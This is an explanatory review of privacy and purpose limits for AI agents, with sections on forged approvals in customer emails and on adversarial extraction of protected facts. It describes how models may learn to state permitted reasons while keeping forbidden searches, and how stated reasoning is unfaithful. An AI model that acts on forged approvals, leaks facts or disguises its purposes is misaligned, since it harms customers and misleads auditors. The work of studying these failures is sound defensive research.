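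Better models may resist these particular claims, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove that there is a limit to how far judgement can improve. Suppose a customer writes to the office assistant that the manager has approved sending her the new price list. In one possible state of the world, $w^+$, the manager has approved it. In another, $w^-$, the customer has made this up. Let $V$ be the checks available to the assistant, and $O_V(w)$ everything it can observe in state $w$ after making them, including its memory and all tool results. If the two states look the same, then

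$$O_V(w^+) = O_V(w^-) = o$$

and the assistant must send the list with the same probability $p$ in both, because its choice can depend only on $o$. It wrongly sends the list in $w^-$ with probability $p$, and wrongly refuses in $w^+$ with probability $1-p$. The two error rates always add up to 1:

$$p + (1-p) = 1, \qquad \max(p,\, 1-p) \geq \tfrac{1}{2}$$

An assistant that always responds to $o$ in the same way is wrong every time in one of the two states. Training can change $p$, but it can't reduce both errors at once, because the assistant sees the same thing in both states.

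The proof assumes that such a pair of states exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't claim that every deployment has one, because that depends on what the agent can verify and what the attacker can control. If managers sign their approvals with a cryptographic key, a customer can't forge them, so the two states no longer look alike. The assistant could also consult the company's approval records or ask the user. But each of these checks covers only some claims, and an attacker can make up others.

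This obstacle is weaker than it sounds, because a company doesn't have to verify every claim. It can require a verified approval for a few consequential actions, such as releasing a price list, and ignore all other evidence for them. That sets $p$ to zero whenever the approval is unverified. The assistant will then hold back some lists the manager did approve, but if it can ask the manager, the customer only has to wait.

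The proof doesn't treat the two errors as equally serious either. Let $q$ be the share of such approvals that are genuine, $c_s$ the cost of wrongly sending and $c_r$ the cost of wrongly refusing. Sending is better on average only if

$$q\,c_r > (1-q)\,c_s$$

If a leaked price list costs the company 50 times as much as a delayed reply, more than 98 per cent of the approvals would have to be genuine. An attacker can also lower this share, $q$, by sending more false approvals.

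Verification is less useful against an email that argues for an action instead of claiming that someone has approved it. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian restricted their attacker to such arguments, it rarely succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 but had a 79 per cent success rate against GPT-5.2. They treat this figure as tentative because the attacker often broke the restriction and invented an agreement. An agent that decides by weighing reasons has no fact to look up, although requiring a verified approval would still block the action.

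### Teaching the judgement

Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, tried to improve models' judgement about what to disclose. Their simpler method is a prompt that makes the model reason explicitly before it answers. For each personal detail, the model decides whether sharing it would be necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate.

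The other method is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), Lan's dissertation, gives the details. GPT-4 wrote about 700 examples, each with a task, a set $A$ of keywords from information the task requires and a set $D$ from information the model should withhold. If the answer is in the right format, the reward is

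$$R = \frac{|A_{\text{present}}|}{|A|} - \frac{|D_{\text{present}}|}{|D|}$$

where "present" means that the keyword appears in the answer. A wrongly formatted answer scores −1. For example, a follow-up email with all four required facts and one of two restricted facts scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. An email with three of the required facts and neither restricted one scores 0.75, so the model can gain by leaving out something useful if that also keeps out something private.

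Lan and colleagues tested both methods on PrivacyLens, a benchmark from 2024 that examines what an assistant does after its tools have returned sensitive details. Its creators had found that models are better at answering questions about privacy norms than at following them when they act. Microsoft, where part of the team worked, published these results, with helpfulness scored from 0 to 3:

| Model | Leakage: original | Leakage: reasoning prompt | Leakage: after training | Helpfulness: original | Helpfulness: reasoning prompt | Helpfulness: after training |
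|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.9% | 28.8% | 31.1% | 1.78 | 1.17 | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.3% | 44.8% | 33.7% | 1.99 | 2.13 | 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 21.3% | 18.5% | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.9% | 42.8% | 33.9% | 2.37 | 2.27 | 2.30 |

Training reduced leakage in three of the four models, and only one of the three, Qwen2.5 14B, became slightly less helpful. Llama seems not to have improved, but its leakage was already low, partly because it did so little for the user. Among its helpful responses, leakage fell from 38.9 to 29.4 per cent. The reasoning prompt alone also reduced leakage in larger models. It lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's leakage from 37.3 to 25.3 per cent but made it slightly less helpful.

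The two trained Qwen models still leaked in about a third of cases. Leakage may be higher in practice. Microsoft found that o3, with a general instruction to respect privacy, leaked in 17.4 per cent of the benchmark's fixed scenarios with two tools, but in 24.3 per cent when it used live tools.

Another weakness is that the reward only looks for keywords, so a model can paraphrase a restricted fact without penalty. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, used human judgements instead. They asked 599 people to compare pairs of agent responses and mark what each one leaked or left out. They then trained small models with a reward based on these answers, and compared them with models trained by Lan and colleagues' method. The tasks involve both tools and stored facts about the user, and the last column adds an instruction to protect privacy:

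| Model | Leaks | Omits something relevant | Does neither | Does neither, with privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% | 10.8% | 57.9% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.4% | 36.1% | 37.3% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.6% | 41.2% | 13.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, keyword reward | 42.9% | 54.2% | 25.7% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, human judgements | 41.2% | 48.8% | 28.1% | 31.8% |

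The researchers kept only scenarios in which a model had leaked, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary use. GPT-5.5 was also one of the two judges, which may have helped its score. The comparison of training methods is more informative. Both methods made Qwen leak far less, but it also left out more of what the task needed, especially with the keyword reward.

Human judgements are also an imperfect standard. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether a response leaked information in only 78 per cent of cases, so a model can't match everyone's view.

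Where it applies, the law offers a more settled standard. *Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to reward a model for correct verdicts on cases under the GDPR, HIPAA and the European Union's AI Act. The model's accuracy rose from 79.7 to 88.3 per cent, but nearly all of the gain came from first training it to imitate a larger model's worked answers, and reinforcement learning added less than one point. PrivacyLens also showed that a model that judges a described case correctly may not act on that judgement when it writes an email.

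### What an agent remembers about people

Judgement becomes harder when an agent stores many facts about a person, because each fact may be appropriate for one task but not another. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) uses ten invented people, each with about 147 stored facts. A model writes messages on a person's behalf for about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. GPT-5 labelled which facts each task required and which were inappropriate, answering as people with different attitudes to privacy. The researchers used a label only if all of these views agreed.

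The violation rate is the share of a person's facts that the model reveals at least once in a task where it shouldn't, over five runs of every task. Completeness is the average share of required facts that the model includes. Both measures are necessary because a model that reveals nothing has no violations.

| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
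| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The models usually chose the right topic but included too much detail. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, for example, it included 81.7 per cent of the required financial facts but also revealed 14.3 per cent of the financial facts it should have withheld. Other errors were cruder, such as telling a landlord about a suspended nursing licence. Telling GPT-5 to include only the minimum reduced violations, but it also left out more of the required facts.

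Violations also build up with use. For GPT-5, they rose from 0.1 per cent after one task to 9.6 per cent after 40, and to 25.1 per cent when each task was run five times. If a model has the same chance $p$ of revealing a fact each time, the chance that it does so at least once in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

An office assistant with a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing a certain fact in each email would have a 63 per cent chance of revealing it at least once in 1,000 emails. An error rate that looks negligible in a test can therefore be too high for a fact that must never get out.

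These scores are for models from 2024 and 2025. Of the tests described here, PrivacyAlign better shows how newer large models perform, although its scores aren't directly comparable with these. Training has continued to help small models. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that, after 48 tasks, an untrained Qwen3 4B had a violation rate of about 26 per cent, compared with 21 per cent with Lan and colleagues' method and less than 5 per cent with a newer method called SELFCI.

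CIMemories has flaws as a benchmark. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) points out that much of the released data is unlabelled, which makes results hard to reproduce, and that some stored facts make sense only alongside others. Each CIMemories task also involves only a single message and no tools.

### Judgement inside enforced limits

A model can lose its trained judgement about privacy without the company noticing. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how further training for a harmless goal, such as helpfulness, can lead a model to disclose stored facts it would previously have left out, for example by mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application. The company would therefore have to repeat its privacy tests after every model update, whereas a mail server's rule against external messages is unaffected by those updates.

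An agent's judgement can also fail under pressure. In *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents*, Das, Sandler and Fioretto (2025) told agents exactly which facts they could and could not share. Another model tried to extract a protected fact over a long conversation, and succeeded in up to 75 per cent of cases. These agents only had to follow the norm, not work it out. The protected facts were in their context throughout, and telling an agent not to reveal a fact protects it much less than keeping it out of the agent's context.

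*HEAMS* (2026), a comparison of memory systems, supports withholding facts before the agent starts to write. Agents with all stored facts in their context revealed 50.8 per cent of the facts they should have withheld. A memory system called MilaMem reduced this to 35.3 per cent, or 16.7 per cent with an added rule that it recall only what the task needs. With the rule, fewer answers were helpful (70.1 per cent, down from 74.9), but the share that were helpful and leaked nothing rose from 30.9 to 46.0 per cent.

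Enforced limits still leave many decisions to the agent. The certificate for the follow-up email has to let the assistant read the customer's contact record, which may mention a late payment as well as her address. Lan and colleagues similarly argue that the information an agent needs is often too entangled with other information to separate strictly. Rules about which records the assistant may open can't determine whether a friendly reminder should mention the late payment. A well-trained model can make that choice, and can ask for clarification when a request is unclear enough to need it.

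The two approaches can therefore work together, as long as the agent's judgement can only narrow its authority. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian propose a similar division where the model reasons about the context and a separate system checks claims against the facts. If the customer asks for the price list and mentions the manager's approval, the assistant can decide that the request is plausible and pass it on to the manager. But it can't release the list until the server receives the manager's own approval. A mistake by the assistant may then cause an unnecessary question or refusal, which the salesperson will notice and can correct.

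## What can a log prove about the purpose of an access?

An agent can make a permitted call for a purpose that isn't permitted. Suppose a company lets its office assistant search the customer history, but only for follow-up emails. A server can check that the assistant was working on a follow-up email when it searched, but not that the search was for that email. An auditor has to work out what the search was for afterwards, from the log.

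Tschantz and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2011, based on their planning account of purpose. The auditor compares two sets of behaviours, where a behaviour is a sequence of states and actions. $B(\ell)$ contains every behaviour that could have produced the log $\ell$. $N(p)$ contains every behaviour open to an actor who plans only for purpose $p$, follows an optimal plan and takes no redundant steps. The result depends on whether the sets overlap:

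| Rule | $B(\ell) \cap N(p)$ is empty | The sets overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Access only for $p$ | The actor broke the rule | Inconclusive |
| Access not for $p$ | The actor obeyed the rule | Inconclusive |

An overlap doesn't prove compliance with an only-for rule, because an actor with another purpose might have done the same things. Tschantz and colleagues think compliance is practically impossible to prove in realistic cases. This doesn't trouble them, because the actor is at least behaving as someone obeying the rule would.

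Under a not-for rule, a log that fits the prohibited purpose could mean a violation, but there may be too many such logs to investigate. Tschantz and colleagues suggest concentrating on those that fit no permitted purpose.

### The physician and the X-ray

Their main example is a physician who takes an X-ray and may send the patient's record to an outside practice for a further test. He owns that practice, so he profits from the referral, but the hospital allows referrals only for treatment.

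The X-ray is enough for a diagnosis with probability 0.9. Otherwise the physician needs the outside test, which works with probability 0.8. A diagnosis is worth 12 however he reaches it. With a discount factor of 0.9, his choices have these values for treatment:

| Situation | Choice | Value |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray is enough | Diagnose at once | 12 |
| X-ray is enough | Send the record, then diagnose | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 |
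| X-ray is not enough | Send the record, then diagnose if the test works | 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 |
| X-ray is not enough | Stop | 0 |

The physician broke the rule if the log shows that the X-ray was enough and he still sent the record, because someone planning only for treatment would not accept 10.8 when 12 was available. If it shows that the X-ray was not enough, sending the record was the best choice for treatment, and the audit finds no violation.

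A program can check this one action at a time. Let $V^p(s)$ be the best value that an actor can achieve for purpose $p$ from state $s$. The value of taking action $a$ first, and then continuing as well as possible, is

$$Q^p(s,a) = r^p(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} t(s,a)(s')\,V^p(s')$$

where $r^p$ is the reward, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $t(s,a)(s')$ the probability of reaching state $s'$. The algorithm has two steps. It looks for redundant actions, which have $Q^p(s,a) \leq 0$ although the actor could have stopped, and for suboptimal ones, which have $Q^p(s,a) < V^p(s)$. A single action of either kind means that the log doesn't fit a plan for $p$.

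Tschantz and colleagues published this version in 2012. The 2011 pseudocode has an error in its second step. That step compares the best values with and without the logged actions, and reports no violation if they match in any one state. They always match in the final state, where no more value can be gained, so the program would miss even the needless referral.

The proof also requires the log to include the X-ray result. If the log lists only "X-ray, referral, diagnosis", the referral may have been necessary, and the audit is inconclusive.

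### Is the profit motive deniable?

Tschantz and colleagues argue that when the X-ray is not enough, the physician has "tenable deniability", because he would have acted the same way for profit. They model profit with a reward of 9 for sending the record, whether or not the X-ray is enough, and 0 for everything else. They state that the treatment plan is also an optimal, non-redundant plan for profit, and the 2012 version repeats this.

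By their own definitions, it isn't. When the X-ray is enough, the treatment plan is to diagnose at once, which earns no profit, while sending the record earns 9. And after a referral, making the diagnosis earns no further profit, so someone who cared only about profit would stop there. The table compares four possible logs with three motives, the last of which gives profit and treatment equal weight:

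| Log | Treatment only | Profit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray is enough; diagnosis | Fits | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
| X-ray is enough; referral; diagnosis | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Fits |
| X-ray is not enough; referral; test works; diagnosis | Fits | Doesn't fit | Fits |
| X-ray is not enough; referral; test fails | Fits | Fits | Fits |

With the printed rewards, a complete log therefore fits both pure motives only when the outside test fails, which happens for 2 per cent of patients. A log that ends with a necessary referral also fits both, because it doesn't show whether the physician then made a diagnosis.

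A physician who wants both the fee and a diagnosis restores the argument. Let $w$ be the weight he gives to profit relative to treatment. When the X-ray is enough, he prefers to send the record first if

$$9w + 10.8 > 12$$

which holds when $w$ is above about 0.13. With equal weights he sends every record, and in the 10 per cent of cases where the X-ray is not enough, his log looks like that of an honest physician. He can't rely on this for long. The chance that three patients in a row all need the referral is 1 in 1,000, so an auditor who examines several logs will probably catch him.

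If $w$ is below 0.13, the physician follows the same plan as one who cares only about treatment. No number of logs can then reveal his interest in the fee, but that interest never changes what he does.

Mixed motives cause more trouble for not-for rules. The needless referral followed by a diagnosis doesn't fit a plan for profit alone, so the audit would wrongly find that the physician obeyed a rule against referrals for profit. Tschantz and colleagues suggest an extra check for people who pursue a prohibited purpose badly, and it would also work here. The auditor looks more closely at actions that fit no permitted purpose but still advance the prohibited one to some degree.

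An organisation can also remove the conflict of interest, so that nobody has to establish a motive. Tschantz and colleagues expect that many hospitals would forbid physicians to refer patients to their own practices, or require a second opinion first.

### What a failed audit means

The audit's proof depends on the auditor's model of the situation. In 2013, Tschantz and colleagues extended the audit to the use of information and listed four possible reasons for a failed audit. The actor may have pursued another purpose, used forbidden information, had a different model of the environment than the auditor, or planned badly. The last two reasons are innocent, and both are plausible for an AI agent.

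In the earlier calculation for the follow-up email, searching the customer history was part of the best plan if it had more than about a 56 per cent chance of improving the draft. If the assistant reasonably put the chance at 60 per cent and the auditor puts it at 50, the auditor will find a violation where there was none.

The 2012 algorithm also reports that a log doesn't fit the purpose if it contains an event the auditor's model treats as impossible. An auditor who forgot that a contact record can mention a complaint might therefore mistake a gap in the model for misconduct. The algorithm requires the actor to do the same thing every time it is in the same state, which a language model may not do.

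Building a good enough model is hard, and solving it can be slow. In the 2012 tests, run on a small laptop, one audit took at most 27 seconds with 1,088 states but up to 70 minutes with 16,250. An office assistant that reads free text could have far more states. For now, it makes more sense to treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate than as a verdict.

### Fuller logs and reruns

A company can record much more about an agent than about an employee, including every tool call, every result and all the text the model received. This helps when the log would otherwise be missing a fact like the X-ray result. For example, if the assistant opened an old invoice to find the customer's address, the auditor can check whether the address was already in its context. But even a complete log doesn't show how much a search was likely to improve the email.

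The company can also rerun the agent with a different input. The log of a necessary referral doesn't show what the physician would have done if the X-ray had been enough for a diagnosis. If he were a program, the auditor could rerun him with one that was. A physician planning only for treatment would then make the diagnosis himself, while one who gave profit equal weight would still send the record.

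The auditor could rerun the office assistant with a different purpose and everything else the same. Suppose the assistant searches the customer history in 80 of 100 runs when the task is to write a follow-up email, and in 78 of 100 when the task is to book a meeting room. The search then has little to do with the email. If the assistant searched in only 3 of the meeting-room runs, the search would clearly depend on the task. The earlier test with a changed payment history is the same kind of rerun.

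These tests show how the agent tends to act in a given kind of situation, but they don't establish its motive on one past occasion. Tschantz and colleagues note that different ways of choosing can lead to the same recorded actions, and an auditor sees only the actions. A rerun produces another set of actions, which the agent may have chosen in a different way. The agent might search the history for a promised discount in some runs and for a past complaint in others, so the share of runs with a search wouldn't show why it searched the first time.

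If the company saved the model's random choices, it might reproduce the original run exactly, but that would only repeat the behaviour already in the log. If the auditor changes the input to test a reason, the agent makes a new decision.

Suppose the physician gives profit a weight of 0.1, and the auditor reruns him with a clear X-ray and a fee of 15 instead of 9. Sending the record first is now worth 1.5 + 10.8 = 12.3, so he makes a needless referral. The rerun proves that a large enough fee can sway him. But in the original case the X-ray was not enough, and he would have sent the record even without a fee, so we still don't know whether he made that referral partly for profit.

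The assistant's disposition usually matters more to a company deciding whether to let it keep its access, because disposition helps predict what the assistant will do next. But a customer who wants to know whether the company misused her payment history last March is asking about a single event. Reruns can make one answer more likely but can't prove it.

### Does an agent's stated reason settle it?

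Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, called a chain of thought, and a company can include this in the log. Tschantz and colleagues considered a similar idea for other actors, in which an auditor with enough authority could require the actor to explain its purpose, then check whether the explanation fits its actions. This would expose some false explanations, but a physician who wants both the fee and the diagnosis can truthfully say that he wanted the diagnosis.

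*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what caused the model's output. A faithful explanation must also be complete, and the physician's answer is not. In the paper's medical example, a model's reasoning might justify a recommendation but omit that the model relied on a spurious correlation. Such an explanation is risky as evidence because it can still be persuasive.

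Recent tests confirm that stated reasons are often unfaithful. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes experiments with six kinds of hint that Chen and colleagues reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews the research, notes that unfaithful reasoning is also frequent in natural settings, without planted hints. It adds that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, and that different measures can disagree on the same data. An auditor therefore can't apply a general rate of honesty to an agent's explanations.

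*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes research finding that a model's written reasoning steps influence its answer more when the problem requires a lot of computation and when the model was trained for reasoning. Deciding to open a mailbox is a simple step, so the model's explanation for it may be less reliable than its working for a difficult calculation.

Training can also make stated reasons less informative. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* points out that developers reward models for reasons that people find good or safe, so models become good at producing them. If a company penalised its assistant whenever it gave a forbidden purpose for a search, the assistant might learn to give a permitted one and keep running the same searches. If the assistant admits that it is searching the history to choose advertising targets, the auditor therefore has good reason to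 investigate, but a permitted reason such as "for the follow-up email" proves little.

*Lie to Me* cites evidence that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than its visible answer, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the two diverge in open-weight models. The company should therefore save the assistant's reasoning from the time of the action for the auditor to read, and not rely on a later explanation.

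*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) studied agents in a social simulation. The agents generally carried out the decisions they stated, but often failed to draw the right conclusion from their own reasoning. An auditor who read only the reasoning could therefore expect a different action from the one the agent took, even if the agent wasn't hiding anything.

The measured rate of mismatch between what the agent said and what it did also varied about tenfold depending on how its decision was extracted. One method took the last matching phrase in the text, and the other had the agent mark its decision with an explicit tag. A company could similarly have its assistant enter the purpose of each search in a fixed field so that the auditor wouldn't misread it, though the entry might still be false.

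### Testing the reason

An auditor can test a stated reason by changing it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) applies this test to models that control physical movement. If someone overwrites "keep to the lane" with "turn right" in a driving model's reasoning, a faithful model has to turn right. For the office assistant, the auditor could replace "I need to find the promised discount" with "the contact record has everything I need". If the assistant searches the history anyway, the written reason probably wasn't controlling the search.

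*It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test that instead alters the factors in the input that the model called decisive, then checks whether the model's behaviour changes as its reasoning implies. This resembles Ward and colleagues' test, which supplies the facts the assistant may be looking for, except that here the assistant's own reasoning determines which facts to supply. If the assistant then stops searching the customer history, its explanation is credible as an account of how it tends to behave. If it keeps searching, the explanation was at best incomplete.

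Developers could also use this test to train models to give more faithful reasons. An agent's explanations would then be a better guide to its future behaviour, and would help auditors choose which reruns are worth doing.

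## What has happened when institutions audited purpose?

Hospitals, police forces and intelligence agencies have long given staff broad access to sensitive records on the condition that they use it only for work. A lookup made out of curiosity looks the same when it happens as one made for work, so these institutions rely heavily on logs and later reviews. Their experience shows how purpose rules work in practice, although they audited employees rather than AI agents.

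### Looking for a reason in the records

A hospital's log typically records who opened a patient's record and when, but not why. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, tried to find the reason elsewhere in the hospital's database. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, that explains why he opened her record. They call the general pattern an explanation template, a database query that leads from the patient, through other tables, to the person who opened the record. An appointment with some other doctor wouldn't count on its own, because it doesn't connect Alice to Dr Dave.

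They tested this on a week's log from the University of Michigan Health System, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 staff to the records of 124,000 patients. Four simple templates (appointments, visits, documents and repeat accesses) explained 90 per cent of the accesses. In most of these, the same person had opened the same record before. That is a weak explanation, because it also covers someone snooping on a record for the second time.

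The templates based on appointments, visits and documents explained only 11 per cent of first accesses. About 75 per cent of first accesses were to patients who had such an event, but the hospital books appointments with a doctor, and its database didn't show which nurses worked with that doctor. Fabbri and LeFevre therefore inferred working groups from the log by clustering people who opened the same records. One group clearly matched the cancer centre. Another matched psychiatric care and included the medical students training there that week. With these groups, the templates explained over 94 per cent of all accesses on the last day of the log.

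To estimate how many of those explanations might be false, the researchers mixed in an equal number of fake accesses, each pairing a random employee with a random patient. When they used appointments, visits and documents, about 93 per cent of the first accesses that the broad groups explained were real. The share fell to 66 per cent when they added laboratory tests, medications and X-rays, because more events create more accidental connections.

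The test with random pairs probably underestimates how often the method would classify a real violation as legitimate, because real snooping isn't random. For example, a nurse who looks up a colleague being treated in her own department belongs to the right working group, so the template would explain her access.

### Rare violations among millions of accesses

If the 94 per cent figure held for the whole week, about 270,000 accesses would remain unexplained. Few of them may be suspicious. The departments with the most unexplained accesses included anaesthesiology and a team of nurses who help with drips throughout the hospital, and the data didn't fully record the work of either.

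Let $\pi$ be the share of all accesses that are improper, $d$ the share of improper accesses that the method leaves unexplained, and $u$ the share of proper accesses that it leaves unexplained. The chance that an unexplained access is improper is

$$P(\text{improper} \mid \text{unexplained}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)\,u}$$

Nobody knows the value of $\pi$, because hospitals only learn of the violations they catch. Suppose it is 1 in 10,000, and the method leaves every improper access unexplained, so $d$ is 1. With $u$ at 0.06, only about 1 in 600 unexplained accesses is improper. If each unexplained access takes five minutes to check, checking the week's list would require more than 560 full-time reviewers. For half of the list to be real violations, the method would have to explain 99.99 per cent of proper accesses.

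A better detector only partly solves this base-rate problem. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a 2014 method by Menon and colleagues that compares each employee's accesses with those of similar employees. It could flag outliers, but it relied on past data from a single site and did not use details such as the time of day. An unusual access may also be proper, as when a specialist sees a patient outside the usual department.

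Fabbri and LeFevre mainly wanted to use explanations to show patients a list of who had opened their records, with a reason for each access, so that patients could report anything suspicious. A patient may recognise a neighbour or a former husband on the list, but an auditor could not.

### When the emergency override becomes routine

Many hospitals let staff override the normal access rules in an emergency, then review the overrides later. If overrides are rare, this should help with the base-rate problem, because reviewers have only a short list of unusual cases to check. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the logs of a hospital that used such a mechanism extensively and found that overrides were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions.

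*Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian thesis, simulated the work of reviewing extensions of staff access rights. At a large hospital, checking every extension was not feasible, and checking even a few per cent was a very large job. The thesis concludes that basing access on decisions about a patient's care, rather than on staff roles, would probably reduce this work. The remedy was therefore to improve the ordinary rules, since care is too unpredictable for strict roles and staff will keep overriding rules that don't fit their work.

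### What police officers type in the reason box

Flock Safety sells American police forces roadside cameras that record the plate, make and model of every passing vehicle. Many forces share their data nationally, so an officer in Texas can search cameras in Oregon. Have I Been Flocked's *How to Request Audit Logs* quotes the company's guide, which says audit logs may show the time of each search, the user's ID, the search terms and the reason.

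The reasons entered for searches are often useless. Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told the Wisconsin Examiner about an audit of 11.4 million searches over six months. For about 14.5 per cent of them, or some 1.65 million, the only reason entered was the word "investigation", and for 22,743 it was just dots. The news site's own analysis found that the Waukesha County Sheriff's Department had entered "f" as its reason 806 times.

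A vague reason gives an auditor little to check, but it doesn't prove misuse, because a detective on a murder case may also type "investigation". Have I Been Flocked's *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse* describes about 400 searches for one plate with the reason "sus". The website concedes that this isn't hard evidence of anything, but says it deserves an investigation. The searches look suspicious because there are so many of them, and the stated reason adds almost nothing.

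In June 2025, Flock introduced a tool to block impermissible searches, such as abortion-related ones in states that prohibit sharing such data. According to the ACLU of South Dakota, officers found that it accepted "investigation" and "hehehe" as entries. EFF pointed out that requiring a case number has the same weakness, because an officer can reuse the number of a legitimate case. Both checks depend on what the officer types, as do databases that require a declared purpose.

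The logs did expose questionable searches when officers were candid about their reasons. Reporters found thousands of searches tagged with terms such as "ICE" and "immigration", according to the ACLU of Oregon. In a review of its work in 2025, EFF reported that more than 80 agencies used language that perpetuates stereotypes about Romani people, often without mentioning a suspected crime. Delaware State Police ran nine searches related to an animal-rights group in one month. These findings can't show how common misuse is, because an officer who wanted to hide a purpose would have typed a different reason.

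After analysing millions of searches, EFF concluded in May 2026 that agencies had moved beyond specific investigations, and blamed the lack of a warrant requirement. The search logs are weaker evidence for that cause, because they don't show what the agencies would have done if they had needed warrants.

Flock has since replaced the text box with a menu of approved reasons. This prevents entries such as "hehehe", but also the candid ones that revealed the problem. From 11 December 2025, the logs that agencies see of searches across the network omit officers' names and plate numbers, according to a police response reproduced in Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*. The stated aim was to protect officers and active investigations, but someone with only these logs can no longer see that one officer has searched for the same plate 400 times.

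### Van Buren v. United States

Even when an audit proves misuse, it may not be a computer crime. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. He had valid access, but department policy limited it to police work. Prosecutors charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to exceed authorized access to a computer.

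In June 2021, the Supreme Court ruled for Van Buren by six votes to three. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) summarises the holding that someone who may obtain information only for certain purposes doesn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by obtaining it for another. Mann, in *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law*, notes that the Justice Department had been pressing for the broader reading.

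The act defines exceeding authorized access as using one's access to obtain information that one is "not entitled so to obtain". The dispute was largely about the word "so". Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, took it to refer to the access the user had been given. On that reading, Van Buren was entitled to obtain plate records because his own login let him see them, whatever his motive. As the Disruptive Competition Project's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* explains, the government and the dissent argued that he wasn't "so" entitled if the rules prohibited him from obtaining that information.

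The majority also relied on the structure of the act, which it read as a test of whether a gate is "up or down", meaning whether a person can enter a computer, or a particular area of it. Finally, according to *Supreme Court Narrows Reach of Federal Computer-Fraud Law*, Barrett wrote that the government's reading would criminalize a "breathtaking amount" of ordinary activity, including breaking a workplace rule by using an office computer for private business.

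In a dissent joined by John Roberts and Samuel Alito, Justice Clarence Thomas argued that what people are entitled to do depends on the circumstances. He compared Van Buren to a valet, who may take a customer's car to park it but not for a joyride. Van Buren was likewise entitled to use the database for police work, but not in exchange for a bribe. The majority worried that this reading would criminalize ordinary activity, but Thomas was not persuaded, because many other federal laws also cover common conduct.

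The dissent's idea of entitlement is close to the one behind a task certificate, which makes purpose part of the permission. Under the majority's test, purpose is irrelevant once the gate is up. Orin Kerr, a law professor whose work the opinion cites, had urged the court to recognise only technical limits as gates, but the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* reports that the court didn't decide the question.

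The ruling concerns one criminal statute, so an employer can still discipline staff for misuse, and other laws may apply. But it gives organisations a reason not to rely on written purpose rules alone. If a company tells salespeople not to search managers' mail but leaves the mailboxes open to them, it may have no claim under this statute when one of them searches the mail anyway.

### The FBI's query standard

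The most closely documented purpose audit concerns Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allowed American agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. The collection also picks up messages to and from Americans, and FBI staff can search it for an American's name. Congress let the law lapse in June 2026, but surveillance can continue for up to a year under an authorisation the surveillance court reportedly gave in March, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

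The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) sets out the standard for queries. The person who runs a query must intend to retrieve foreign intelligence, have specific facts that make it likely the query will do so, and design it to avoid retrieving other information. Only the first is about purpose. A reviewer can more easily check the other two, which concern facts and search terms.

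From about 2016, Justice Department lawyers who reviewed the queries found a growing number that broke the rules. Some FBI staff misunderstood the standard, and a tool for running many queries at once could turn one bad decision into thousands of violations. In 2018, the surveillance court found that the FBI's practices were inconsistent with the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. The FBI then required staff to give a reason for each query about an American, but let them choose it from a menu.

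The violations continued. In one case, the FBI ran a batch of queries on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The court doubted that choosing from a menu amounted to stating the facts behind a query. In late 2021, the FBI required staff to write an explanation, at first before viewing the results and later before running the query. This replaced a menu with free text, the reverse of Flock's later change. The format probably matters less than whether anyone reads the answers. Lawyers regularly reviewed the FBI's explanations, but nobody seems to have followed up on most of the dots that Flock users entered as reasons.

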